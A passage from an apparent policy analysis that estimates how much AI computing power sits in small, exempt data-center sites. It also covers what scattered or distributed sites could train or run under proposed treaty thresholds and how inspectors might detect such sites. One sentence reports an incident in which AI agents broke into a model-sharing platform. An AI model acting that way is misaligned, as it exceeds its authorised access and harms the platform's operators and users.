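The "Other" category doesn't correspond to the small-site tail, because large owners have small sites too. xAI reportedly built a data center in Atlanta with about 12,000 chips, when its two main sites in and around Memphis had a combined 550,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon has much smaller installations through a service called Outposts, which places Amazon's own racks in customers' buildings. An ownership table counts such a rack with the hyperscalers, but an inspector would find it at the customer's site, such as a factory.

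The opposite case, a small owner in a large site, is probably more common. A biotech firm that owns 40 H100s may keep them in a rented corner of a 20-megawatt hall, and a rule that adds up chips by building would count them as part of a large declared site. Most firms that need AI chips don't own any, and Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that rents them out.

Location data avoids this problem. Epoch AI searches for AI data centers in news reports, building permits and satellite pictures, and estimates a site's power from its outdoor cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that this work had located 15% of the world's stock. That percentage dates from November 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that 13 American sites then had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered. The same sites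 would be only about 12% of a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents.

The located share has since tripled. *Largest AI Data Center* put it at 26% on 31 March 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% for September, across 86 sites. Epoch AI's newest estimate is 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%, so anywhere from a fifth to more than two thirds of the world's AI computing power could still be at unknown addresses.

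Most of those addresses are probably not small by a treaty's standards. Epoch AI mainly starts with the largest sites and works down, and with some exceptions it leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power. But a 90-megawatt site could hold more than 60,000 H100s, so this group includes sites that would exceed almost every threshold in the proposals. The search has also focused mostly on the United States. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites were in China, and attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify.

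Epoch AI's *Data centers*, which now covers 99 sites, counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are within roughly 10 kilometres of each other. Under a treaty that counted each building separately, the same data would contain more sites, and smaller ones.

Pilz and Heim's 2023 count is the only worldwide count of data centers by size in this literature, and it predates most of today's accelerators. Its range for sites above 10 megawatts is a 70% confidence interval. Koopmanschap and Barten report that this range is probably too low because the count misses some company-owned and Chinese facilities. The count can still be used to check estimates. For example, an estimate that requires 50,000 AI sites above 0.1 megawatts is probably wrong if there were at most 30,000 data centers of any kind above that size.

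The number of H100-equivalents these power figures can support depends on the type of chip. CoreWeave ended 2024 with 250,000 chips on 360 megawatts, and Epoch AI used the company's accounts to derive an average of 1,472 watts for each H100, including its share of the server and network. A B200 needs about 2,080 watts but does the work of more than two H100s. One megawatt of computing equipment therefore supports about 680 H100s, or enough B200s to equal about 1,100 H100s. The usual rule of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent gives 1,000 per megawatt, which falls between the two.

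### What happened when the EU asked

The European Union has tried to build a register of data centers above a certain size. Its energy efficiency rules require any data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report its energy and water use each year. A room full of accelerators would reach that threshold at between 340 and 550 H100-equivalents.

The first round of reporting, in 2024, covered 770 data centers. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) compares this with an estimated 2,199 in the whole EU, a reporting rate of 35%. Reports came from 335 of an estimated 456 data centers in Germany, 18 of 123 in Ireland and 7 of 103 in Sweden. The study had no usable reports from six countries.

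The 35% is not a compliance rate, because the estimate of 2,199 includes sites below 500 kilowatts that had no duty to report. The estimate also relies heavily on an online directory that data centers join voluntarily. About 100 sites below the threshold reported anyway, 57 of them in Germany, where national law sets the threshold at 300 kilowatts. Nobody knew how many sites were above 500 kilowatts, so nobody could calculate what proportion of them had reported. An inspectorate with a declaration threshold would have the same difficulty unless it had an independent count of the sites above the threshold.

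Late software and missed deadlines caused some of the gaps, and later rounds should fix those. Others will last longer. Colocation operators often did not have their tenants' data, or had signed contracts that kept them from sharing it. Uptime Institute (2026), an industry research firm, also found that several large hyperscalers had refused to report and had told colocation operators not to report any building where they were the only tenant. They feared publication, with some reason, because the Netherlands had posted all of its 2024 forms. In September, Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) concluded that confidentiality worries had compromised the second round too. A building's absence from the EU database is therefore poor evidence that it is small.

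The forms cover power, water, waste heat and general server capacity, but not the number of accelerators. Of the 698 sites with a reported size, 241 (35%) were below one megawatt. These 241 sites would have only 14% of the reported capacity even if each were at the top of its size band and every larger site were at the bottom of its own. Their true share of the reported capacity must therefore be lower. However, the data omit many sites below 500 kilowatts and many of the hyperscalers' largest buildings.

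### Servers, shops and gaming cards

A small site might have anything from one weak chip to several racks, and total computing power depends more on the hardware at each site than on the number of sites. The table below gives four hypothetical cases, each deliberately set high.

| Hypothetical stock | H100-equivalents | Compared with 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| One million shops and factories with one Nvidia T4 each | 66,000 | 0.3% |
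| 1,000 universities with 300 H100s each | 300,000 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 companies with one server of eight H100s each | 800,000 | 4% |
| 30 million gaming cards, each a tenth as fast as an H100 | 3 million | 15% |

Edge sites are the clearest example of many chips adding up to little computing power. The T4, a small card for running trained models, has about a fifteenth of an H100's speed. Even a million T4s would add too little to change a rounded estimate of the world total.

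There are few university clusters, and many would exceed the lowest thresholds anyway. Stanford's Marlowe cluster has 248 H100s and Princeton bought 300 in 2024, which are large numbers for a university. Surely fewer than a thousand universities have that many.

Ordinary company servers could matter much more, because one server with eight H100s has as much computing power as about 120 shops with a T4 each, and it fits in a cupboard with good cooling. Cost limits how many of these servers companies can buy. At around $250,000 each, 100,000 of them would cost $25 billion, about an eighth of Nvidia's data-center revenue for 2025. Businesses could have spent that over several years, but hyperscalers, neoclouds and governments account for so much of Nvidia's sales that 100,000 is probably near the top of the range.

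Gaming cards add little computing power at any one address but a significant amount in total. Roughly thirty million graphics cards for desktop computers are sold each year. If an average card has a tenth of the computing power of an H100, which is a reasonable guess, a year's sales equal about three million H100s. Several years of sales could rival all the accelerators in "Other" combined. Epoch AI leaves gaming cards and the chips in self-driving cars out of its count of Nvidia's sales, so the 20.2 million does not include them. A treaty should count gaming cards towards a site's total. If it does, any estimate based on accelerator sales will be too low for studios and internet cafés that own dozens.

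### Low and high cases

The estimate below divides the stock into two parts. The hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI have 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and everyone else ("Other" plus the official Chinese purchases) has 4.5 million. Each part has an assumed low and high share in sites below a given size. These shares are judgments, since no source gives them, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the sum.

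| Sites with fewer than | Large owners' chips in such sites | Everyone else's chips in such sites | H100-equivalents, low to high | Share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% to 10% | 20% to 60% | 1.1 to 4.3 million | 5% to 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% to 1% | 8% to 35% | 370,000 to 1.7 million | 2% to 9% |
| 100 | 0 to 0.1% | 3% to 15% | 130,000 to 690,000 | 0.7% to 3% |
| 16 | 0 | 1% to 6% | 45,000 to 270,000 | 0.2% to 1.3% |

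Each row includes the rows below it. The other assumptions are these:

- The stock is 20.2 million H100-equivalents, everything that Epoch AI estimates chipmakers had delivered by the end of 2025. Chips in storage count, and no chip has worn out.
- A site is everything in one building, whoever owns it. If a treaty counted each tenant of a colocation hall separately, every figure would rise.
- Large owners build for scale. The low case gives them almost nothing below 10,000, and the high case allows for older cloud buildings and for racks in customers' premises.
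- In the low case, neoclouds and Chinese cloud companies own most of the remaining chips and keep them in large halls. In the high case, many of those halls are below 10 megawatts, and businesses and laboratories own more of the chips themselves.
- Gaming cards, car chips, accelerators from before 2022 and chips from other designers are left out.
- Nobody is scattering chips on purpose.

The high case passes a rough test against the older building counts. If sites with 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents average 3,000, it implies about 850 of them. If sites with 100 to 1,000 average 300, it implies another 3,500. Together, these sites would make up 14% of all data centers above 0.1 megawatts if Pilz and Heim's upper figure of 30,000 is right, but over 40% if the lower figure of 10,000 is. A share over 40% is hard to believe, so the high case looks generous. Its 9% share for sites below 1,000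 H100-equivalents is also under the 14% ceiling from the EU data, which is mildly reassuring, although that ceiling applies to ordinary computing in one region.

The bottom row, for sites below 16, has the weakest support. Its range corresponds to 5,600 to 34,000 servers with eight H100s each. The low figure averages fewer than 30 servers per country, and the high one would require about $8 billion of purchases, so neither is absurd. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro could narrow the range considerably, because their order books show how many customers bought only one or two servers.

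Computing power is spread unevenly across sites, which matters to anyone drafting a threshold. The five largest sites that Epoch AI has located now have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents together, more than the high estimate for all sites below 10,000 H100-equivalents combined at the end of 2025. Lowering a threshold from 1,000 to 100 would add between 240,000 and 1 million H100-equivalents to the register, but it would also mean finding and listing perhaps 800 to 3,500 more sites.

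The stock of computing power has grown since those ownership figures. The 99 sites Epoch AI has located have 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. Epoch calculated 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt for one large Texas site in March, and at that density the 99 sites would hold about 13.6 million. If that is 46% of the world's installed total, the total is near 30 million, with an uncertainty range of 17 to 45 million. If the shares in the table had stayed the same, every amount in it would be about 50% larger. But those shares may well have fallen, since the hyperscalers' share was rising until the end of 2025.

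The estimate would not hold if a government deliberately scattered its accelerators across small sites, because it could put as many there as it could buy. Smuggled chips, or chips with no known owner, may already be in such places. For a country suspected of cheating, the upper limit on the number of chips in small sites is the number it could have obtained.

The data are not detailed enough to produce this table for a single country. Epoch AI sorts chips by owner and does not report which country they are in, and American hyperscalers often build abroad. Its list of sites has limited coverage outside the United States, and the EU's register has no column for accelerators. To judge whether 5,000 missing chips could plausibly be in one country's server rooms, inspectors would need that government's import records and a survey of its businesses by someone they trusted.

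## What exempt sites could do alone and together

A drafter cannot work out what small sites could compute just from an estimate of how many chips they hold. A small site needs a long time to train a large model alone, but several sites sharing the work can finish sooner. Running a trained model takes little time and almost no cooperation between sites, so a threshold based on training times restricts this use least.

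### One site on its own

A simple division gives the time that a site needs for a training run:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data or for each other. An H100 has a peak speed of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. At 50% utilization, 16 H100s perform 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, operations per second. A run of 10²² FLOP takes them about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and one of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or about two years.

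The table does the same calculation for larger sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* lists the laws and proposals that use these totals.

| Total FLOP | What applies above it | 16 H100s | 100 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring, in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 7.3 days | 28 hours | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10²³ | Ban on fine-tuning, same draft | 73 days | 12 days | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
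| 10²⁴ | Ban on training, same draft | 2 years | 117 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁵ | Safety evaluations, EU AI Act | 20 years | 3.2 years | 117 days | 12 days |
| 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports, California's SB 53 | 200 years | 32 years | 3.2 years | 117 days |

The times in the table assume a skilled operator. They double with 16-bit numbers, which is why 1,000 H100s needed a little over three weeks for 10²⁴ FLOP in the earlier example. Meta reported about 40% utilization when it trained Llama 3.1 in 16-bit arithmetic, and at that rate 16 H100s would need five years for 10²⁴ FLOP. A drafter should still use the faster times, because a threshold has to work against skilled operators.

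The second row shows a weak spot in the draft treaty. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, for example to improve it at one kind of task. A site with exactly 16 H100s needs two years to reach the limit for training a new model, but it could pass the limit for fine-tuning in ten weeks. If capable models are already available for download, a single small site is more likely to break the fine-tuning limit than the limit for new models.

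Two years also sounds like a safe margin, but that depends on how long an operator is willing to wait. In a fast-moving field, a long run is a poor investment, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods will finish first. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

longest run = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware + growth in software + growth in spending)

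Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. Computing per dollar currently grows by a factor of about 1.37 each year, the efficiency of training methods by a factor of 3, and spending on frontier training runs by a factor of 3.5. The logarithms add up to 2.67, so the longest sensible run is 0.37 years, or about four and a half months. In that time 16 H100s would perform less than 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

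The more a treaty slowed progress, the more sense it would make for an evader to run a few chips for a long time. The study assumes that under the draft agreement hardware would improve by 6% a year, software by 50% and spending by 3%. The formula then gives 740 days, which is just enough time for 16 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

At the other end of the table, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 117 days, which fits within even the shorter limit. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released this year, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Before then, few outsiders would have thought that was enough for a leading model. The figure covers later training stages as well as the first, and many of the models used considerably less,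 as backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). It presumably leaves out the experiments through which Anthropic learned to train so efficiently, and a newcomer would have to repeat some of those or copy the results.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about ten megawatts, so it is small only compared with the highest reporting thresholds. But Executive Order 14110 required reports only from clusters larger than roughly 100,000 H100s. A 10,000-H100 site could have trained most of this year's Claude models, one at a time, in under four months each, without having to report under the order.

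Such a site may be unable to train the very largest models. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, had guessed in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that the biggest models of 2026 took around 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Replying to backslashN, Nesov noted that "most" means Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more than 10²⁶, and gave an example in which Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶. A site with 10,000 H100s would need almost a year to do that much computation.

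In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss some capable models. He says relying on it alone left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. Training time is proportional to total compute, so a site a tenth of the size can reach a limit ten times lower in the same time. A drafter who wants to stop runs of 10²⁵ FLOP has to watch sites of 1,000 H100s, each of which could do such a run in 117 days.

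### Sites that share one run

In ordinary training, a developer puts copies of a model on many groups of chips and gives each group different data. At each step, each group calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. The groups then average their adjustments before continuing. A step may take only seconds, so the groups need extremely fast links. For years, this requirement kept large training runs inside single buildings.

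Low-communication training skips most of these exchanges. Each site trains its own copy of the shared model for dozens of steps. The sites then average the changes to their copies and apply the average to the shared model, which every site uses to start the next round. They can also send less data by holding the smallest changes for a later exchange. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so some of the work is wasted, and the waste tends to grow with the number of sites.

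Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two ways of using these methods. In distributed training, one organization coordinates several locations, as OpenAI and Google have done with large data centers for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. In decentralized training, independent contributors offer their own computers and nobody is fully in charge. A government that wanted to break a treaty would use distributed training. Decentralized training could cause a breach that no government had planned, and it has produced the largest public experiment so far.

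That experiment produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Volunteers trained it over ordinary internet connections on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Anyone with suitable hardware could join and earn rewards, and software scored each contribution before adding it to the model. An average of 16.9 participants, and at most 20, contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Each participant needed slightly more computing power than the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so their sites would not have been exempt.

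The connections carried at most 500 megabits per second down and 110 up, which many homes with fibre can match. The participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of 146, which reduced traffic more than 4,000-fold compared with sending full updates at every step. Each round had 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet, had 10 billion parameters and was trained at up to 14 sites. Its chips spent about 82% of their time computing, even though the sites exchanged updates less often.

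The 94.5% measures only idle time, not how much the model learned from each operation. The best evidence on learning is a comparison with models trained in one place. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, scored 65.6%, and K2, a model with 65 billion parameters, scored 65.5%. Covenant-72B did worse than both on two tests of everyday reasoning, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differed in training data and methods, so the scores can't isolate the effect of distance. They do show that any loss from distance was small enough to leave a working model. INTELLECT-1 had scored only 32.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%.

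Google DeepMind ran a better-controlled comparison. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that a 12-billion-parameter model was trained across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The run was more than 20 times faster than conventional training would have been over the same distances. In separate tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, those trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for those trained conventionally. The technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), found that the two methods produced similar quality in models of up to 9 billion parameters, with the work divided among eight groups of chips.

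Some of the project's most striking results come from simulation, including the figures for millions of chips and for the bandwidth that eight data centers would need. The team physically used on the order of a thousand chips. But its tests on real models did show that a run can continue when a whole group of chips drops out, and that the group can rejoin later. Closing one participating room would therefore not stop the run. Inspectors would need to find most of the others too. Kryś and colleagues raise a similar worry about decentralized networks, which may have no single operator whom a government could order to stop.

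All of these training runs are still far smaller than those at the frontier. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and token, which gives about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP for Covenant-72B. That is half the total that Scher and colleagues would ban, about a 140th of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, and a 200th of 10²⁶. By the same rule, the largest run in the Google DeepMind paper with a published amount of data used 3 × 10²² FLOP. The gap is closing, since Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had some fifteen months earlier. If that pace held, a public run of this kind would reach 10²⁶ FLOP around the middle of 2029. But two runs are too few to establish a trend, and volunteers may run out of money long before the method reaches its limits.

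Nobody has publicly trained a frontier model across exempt sites, and the argument that someone could relies on modelling. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes that sites below the proposed reporting thresholds could together exceed the training limits in current laws and proposals, though this would cost more than using a single large site.

Its author, Robi Rahman, concedes several weaknesses:

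- **Data.** The model assumes an endless supply of good text. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the runs would need tens of trillions of different tokens, more than anyone has so far assembled from the open web. An evader would have to reuse text, and a model learns less from each repetition.
- **Extrapolation.** The estimates of wasted work come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. The study extends them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to as many as 250 times the number of copies. It could be wrong in either direction.
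- **Exposure.** The study allows the evader up to two years. Every extra month gives an employee another chance to talk and inspectors another chance to notice something, so a real evader would probably choose a shorter run and a weaker model.

Rahman replies that six months would still be enough to pass the limits, and that Covenant-72B, which appeared after the first version of the simulator, did better than the simulator had assumed. Both replies are fair, but the limits measure only the number of operations, and a model trained across many sites can be worse than one trained with the same number of operations at a single site. The finding is most convincing for the lowest limits. Volunteers' public training runs have already come within a factor of two of 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas 10²⁶ requires a scale that nobody has tried in distributed training.

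Spreading a training run across many sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs. Kryś and colleagues make this point in arguing that the new methods have not made computing power irrelevant, and they expect hyperscalers to keep their lead. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 117 days takes 10,000 H100s even at full utilization, and more if they are far apart. By the estimate in the previous section, sites with fewer than 16 H100-equivalents hold between 45,000 and 270,000 in total, which would be enough in principle. But the chips belong to thousands of hospitals, firms and universities that have their own uses for them, and a government could not quietly borrow a large share.

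A government could more plausibly scatter chips that it had bought for the purpose. If the 5,000 missing accelerators in the first section's example were H100s, they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 23 days in one warehouse. They would take longer if spread across several hundred rooms, and how much longer depends on the assumptions above. An inspectorate should therefore worry less about ordinary small data centers than about chips that enter small sites without a record.

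### Running finished models

Training is hard to do on scattered chips because the sites have to keep one model consistent. Running a finished model, or inference, requires no such coordination, because sites with copies of the same model file can answer different questions without exchanging messages. Slow connections between sites therefore barely reduce their output, and a hundred sites can do a hundred times the work of one.

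A small site can also run a much larger model than it can train. A room with 16 H100s has 1,280 GB of memory. Training takes 14 bytes per parameter, so the room has enough memory to train a model of about 91 billion parameters. Running a model can take only one byte per parameter, so the same room could hold a model with more than a trillion parameters, with some memory left over for the text the model is processing.

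An exempt room could do a meaningful amount of text generation. Producing one token takes roughly two operations for each parameter in use, and many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. If a model uses 100 billion, each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations. Chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory, so they run well below peak speed. At 10% of peak, sixteen H100s would produce about 16,000 tokens a second, enough for some 300 copies of the model to write 50 tokens a second each, far faster than any person types. The 5,000 missing accelerators, in rooms of 16, could run about 100,000 copies. These are rough figures that could easily be off by a factor of three.

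The training-time formula doesn't apply to running a model, because running one doesn't require completing a fixed amount of computation. A site that is too slow to train anything useful in two years can run a useful model immediately. If a drafter justifies a threshold by training times alone, the justification doesn't account for how many copies of a model exempt sites might run.

Whether this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. If it limits only the training of new models, hospitals, ministries and other small sites can run any number of copies of existing models without breaking a rule. If it also forbids some uses, such as having AI agents carry out restricted research, small sites become a good place for those uses. Kryś and colleagues note that running a powerful model at scale still takes specialized chips, which are mostly in large centers and cost more than most people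 can pay. That gives governments some control over private groups, but it is weaker protection against a state that already has the chips.

The line between training a model and running it is also less clear than it used to be. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90% to 99% of total training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most of that work is running the model to produce attempts, which separate sites can do with little contact. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect these later stages to suit scattered computers particularly well.

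The gains from these stages can be large. Anthropic's chief science officer measures progress in the first stage by loss, the size of a model's errors in predicting text. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite its lower loss. The companies measured loss on different data, so only comparisons within one company are reliable.

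Under a treaty, a group of exempt sites might therefore make a published model considerably more capable without doing the communication-heavy part of training. The draft by Scher and colleagues addresses this with its lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for fine-tuning. But sites that generate the attempts look like sites that answer customers' questions, and exempt sites are not inspected.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

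The calculations so far are for December 2026, but better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, a model that takes *C* operations now will take *C* ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years.

Estimates of *g* have risen. Anson Ho and colleagues found gains of roughly threefold a year in a 2024 study of language models, and Scher and colleagues use a similar figure. In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and other colleagues, estimated about sixfold a year. The table starts with a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and shows how many H100s could train an equally capable one in 117 days, at the same utilization as before.

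| Years from now | FLOP, if needs fall threefold a year | H100s | FLOP, if needs fall sixfold a year | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 10²⁶ | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,300 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,100 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 280 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 370 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 46 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 120 | 7.7 × 10²² | 8 |

At the older rate, a site with 1,000 H100s could train this model after 2.1 years, and a site with 16 could do it after 5.9. At the newer rate, the waits are 1.3 and 3.6 years. Lowering the threshold from 1,000 H100s to 16 therefore adds less than four years of delay at the older rate and a little over two at the newer one. An evader willing to run 16 H100s for two years instead of 117 days could start sooner, after 4.2 years at the older rate or 2.6 at the newer one.

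However, small sites may not benefit from the full rate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little at small scale and more as training runs grow. In an invented example, one design is 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A rate measured on the largest models would overstate what an exempt site gains.

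A small-scale experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of the best public training recipes and text collections from various years between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a site with 16 H100s would need ten years to catch up with today's 10²⁶ FLOP model. But such a site could use far more than 10¹⁹ FLOP, the benchmarks were fairly easy, and the experiment left out reinforcement learning. The true rate for small sites is probably between 1.9-fold and 6-fold a year, a range too wide to be much help in designing a treaty that has to last a decade.

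Today's frontier would matter less in four years if newer models had overtaken it and defences had improved. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defences are good enough. That is reasonable while the frontier keeps moving, but if an agreement stopped large sites from training stronger models, the frontier would stop moving and the small sites would catch up with it.

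Scher and colleagues address this problem by restricting research as well as chips. Their draft would ban work that makes training more efficient, so that the computing power needed for a dangerous model stops falling and the threshold remains useful. The reasoning is sound, and no chip threshold can stay fixed for long without a similar restriction. But inspectors would find it much harder to check for banned research than for a room full of accelerators.

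Efficiency research doesn't need a large site, at least in its early stages. The biggest runs by Patel and Han would each take about ten minutes on 16 H100s. Exempt sites would therefore be the obvious place to do forbidden research, and inspectors who had agreed not to look at them could hardly enforce the ban there. The scale problem that Davidson describes gives some protection, since a result at 10¹⁹ FLOP may not hold at 10²⁵, and testing it at that scale would require a large site that inspectors watch.

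The ban might also cover the wrong work. In Patel and Han's results, better data contributed over three times as much as better model designs. People filter and clean collections of text for search engines, translation and libraries, and a rule that forbade them to do it well would be hard to write. AI systems can also do some of the research now. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects progress to speed up as they take on more of it, even if training runs don't grow much. A few hundred copies of a capable model at an exempt site could work on better training methods without anyone hiring a researcher.

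backslashN describes a proposal with the opposite approach to research, called Plan A, which would publish advances in algorithms on the reasoning that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN fears that Anthropic's disclosure brings the day when unmonitored computing power becomes dangerous much closer. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. In Nesov's example, new methods have cut the requirement threefold since Fable 5.0, and a model at that level would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, well beyond any small site today. That answer is right for now, but it covers only a single year's progress. Publishing every advance would also let small sites use research that only large ones could carry out, so a drafter who follows Plan A needs a lower threshold than one who restricts research.

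Even an imperfect ban would slow progress at exempt sites. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues aims to stop efficiency gains altogether, but Rahman, after corresponding with them, assumed that efficiency would still improve by 50% a year under it. At that rate, it would take 16 years, rather than 3.6 or 5.9, before 16 H100s could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model in a 117-day run.

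## Following chips into sites too small to find from outside

An exemption for small sites fails if a government can move chips into unlisted rooms without anyone noticing, however slowly training methods improve. Inspectors can look for those rooms from outside, using satellites and electricity records, or trace chips through sales records to identify any that are missing. Looking from outside works mainly for sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, far above most proposed thresholds. For smaller sites, inspectors depend on records and on people willing to talk.

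### How the signs fade with size

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared what an outsider could see of data centers of three sizes. Their percentages for cooling equipment come from a US government survey that counted about 5.9 million commercial buildings. Multiplying the percentages by that count gives the rough totals in the table.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power draw | Cooling equipment | US commercial buildings with the same kind of equipment | Other customers with similar power use |
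|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of those up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or a concrete pad | 3%, or about 180,000, have central chillers | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A few small units with outdoor condensers | 43%, or about 2.5 million, have packaged air conditioning | Millions of mid-size businesses |

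A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because its computers fit in about 2,000 square metres but need the sort of cooling plant that normally serves a much larger building. Among buildings of more than 18,500 square metres, 43% have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. That 3% still amounts to well over 100,000 buildings in the United States, so an analyst has to judge how large the towers are as well as whether they exist.

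Finding smaller sites also requires sharper images. Epoch AI identifies cooling units by counting their fans, which requires images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 metres wide, good enough to show builders clearing land. A 12-metre container with 100 H100s inside would be about one pixel long in these images. Scher and Thiergart point out that even a clear picture of a data center is unlikely to reveal whether it runs AI. They suggest using infrared images to tell whether a data center is in use, because constant running and cooling may keep its temperature within a narrow range all day.

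Electricity records give another clue, because a data center's load is nearly flat while most commercial buildings use less power at night. But cold stores and telephone exchanges also have flat loads, and an owner can avoid the utility's records by running generators. Neither a plain warehouse nor a steady load of one megawatt is suspicious on its own, but a plain warehouse with that load deserves a visit. At the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, the load is about that of two home car chargers, and this method no longer helps.

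The line at 10 megawatts rests largely on one experiment. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that picks out data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are very few, and a program that finds half of all small data centers would miss all four one time in sixteen. The sample also had no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites the program found, so its perfect score above 10 megawatts is hard to interpret.

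Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on a single analysis, and that more effort might find smaller sites. Intelligence agencies may also have methods that do not appear in open research. Some known methods can confirm a suspicion but cannot search a country. Ground sensors, for example, can pick up vibration from fans and compressors, but only close to the building. All these estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

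### The chip ledger

Records don't lose their value in the same way, because a sale of eight chips can leave as clear an entry as a sale of 8,000. Every accelerator comes from one of a few factories and has to be somewhere afterwards:

chips made or imported = declared + exempt + exported + scrapped + unexplained balance

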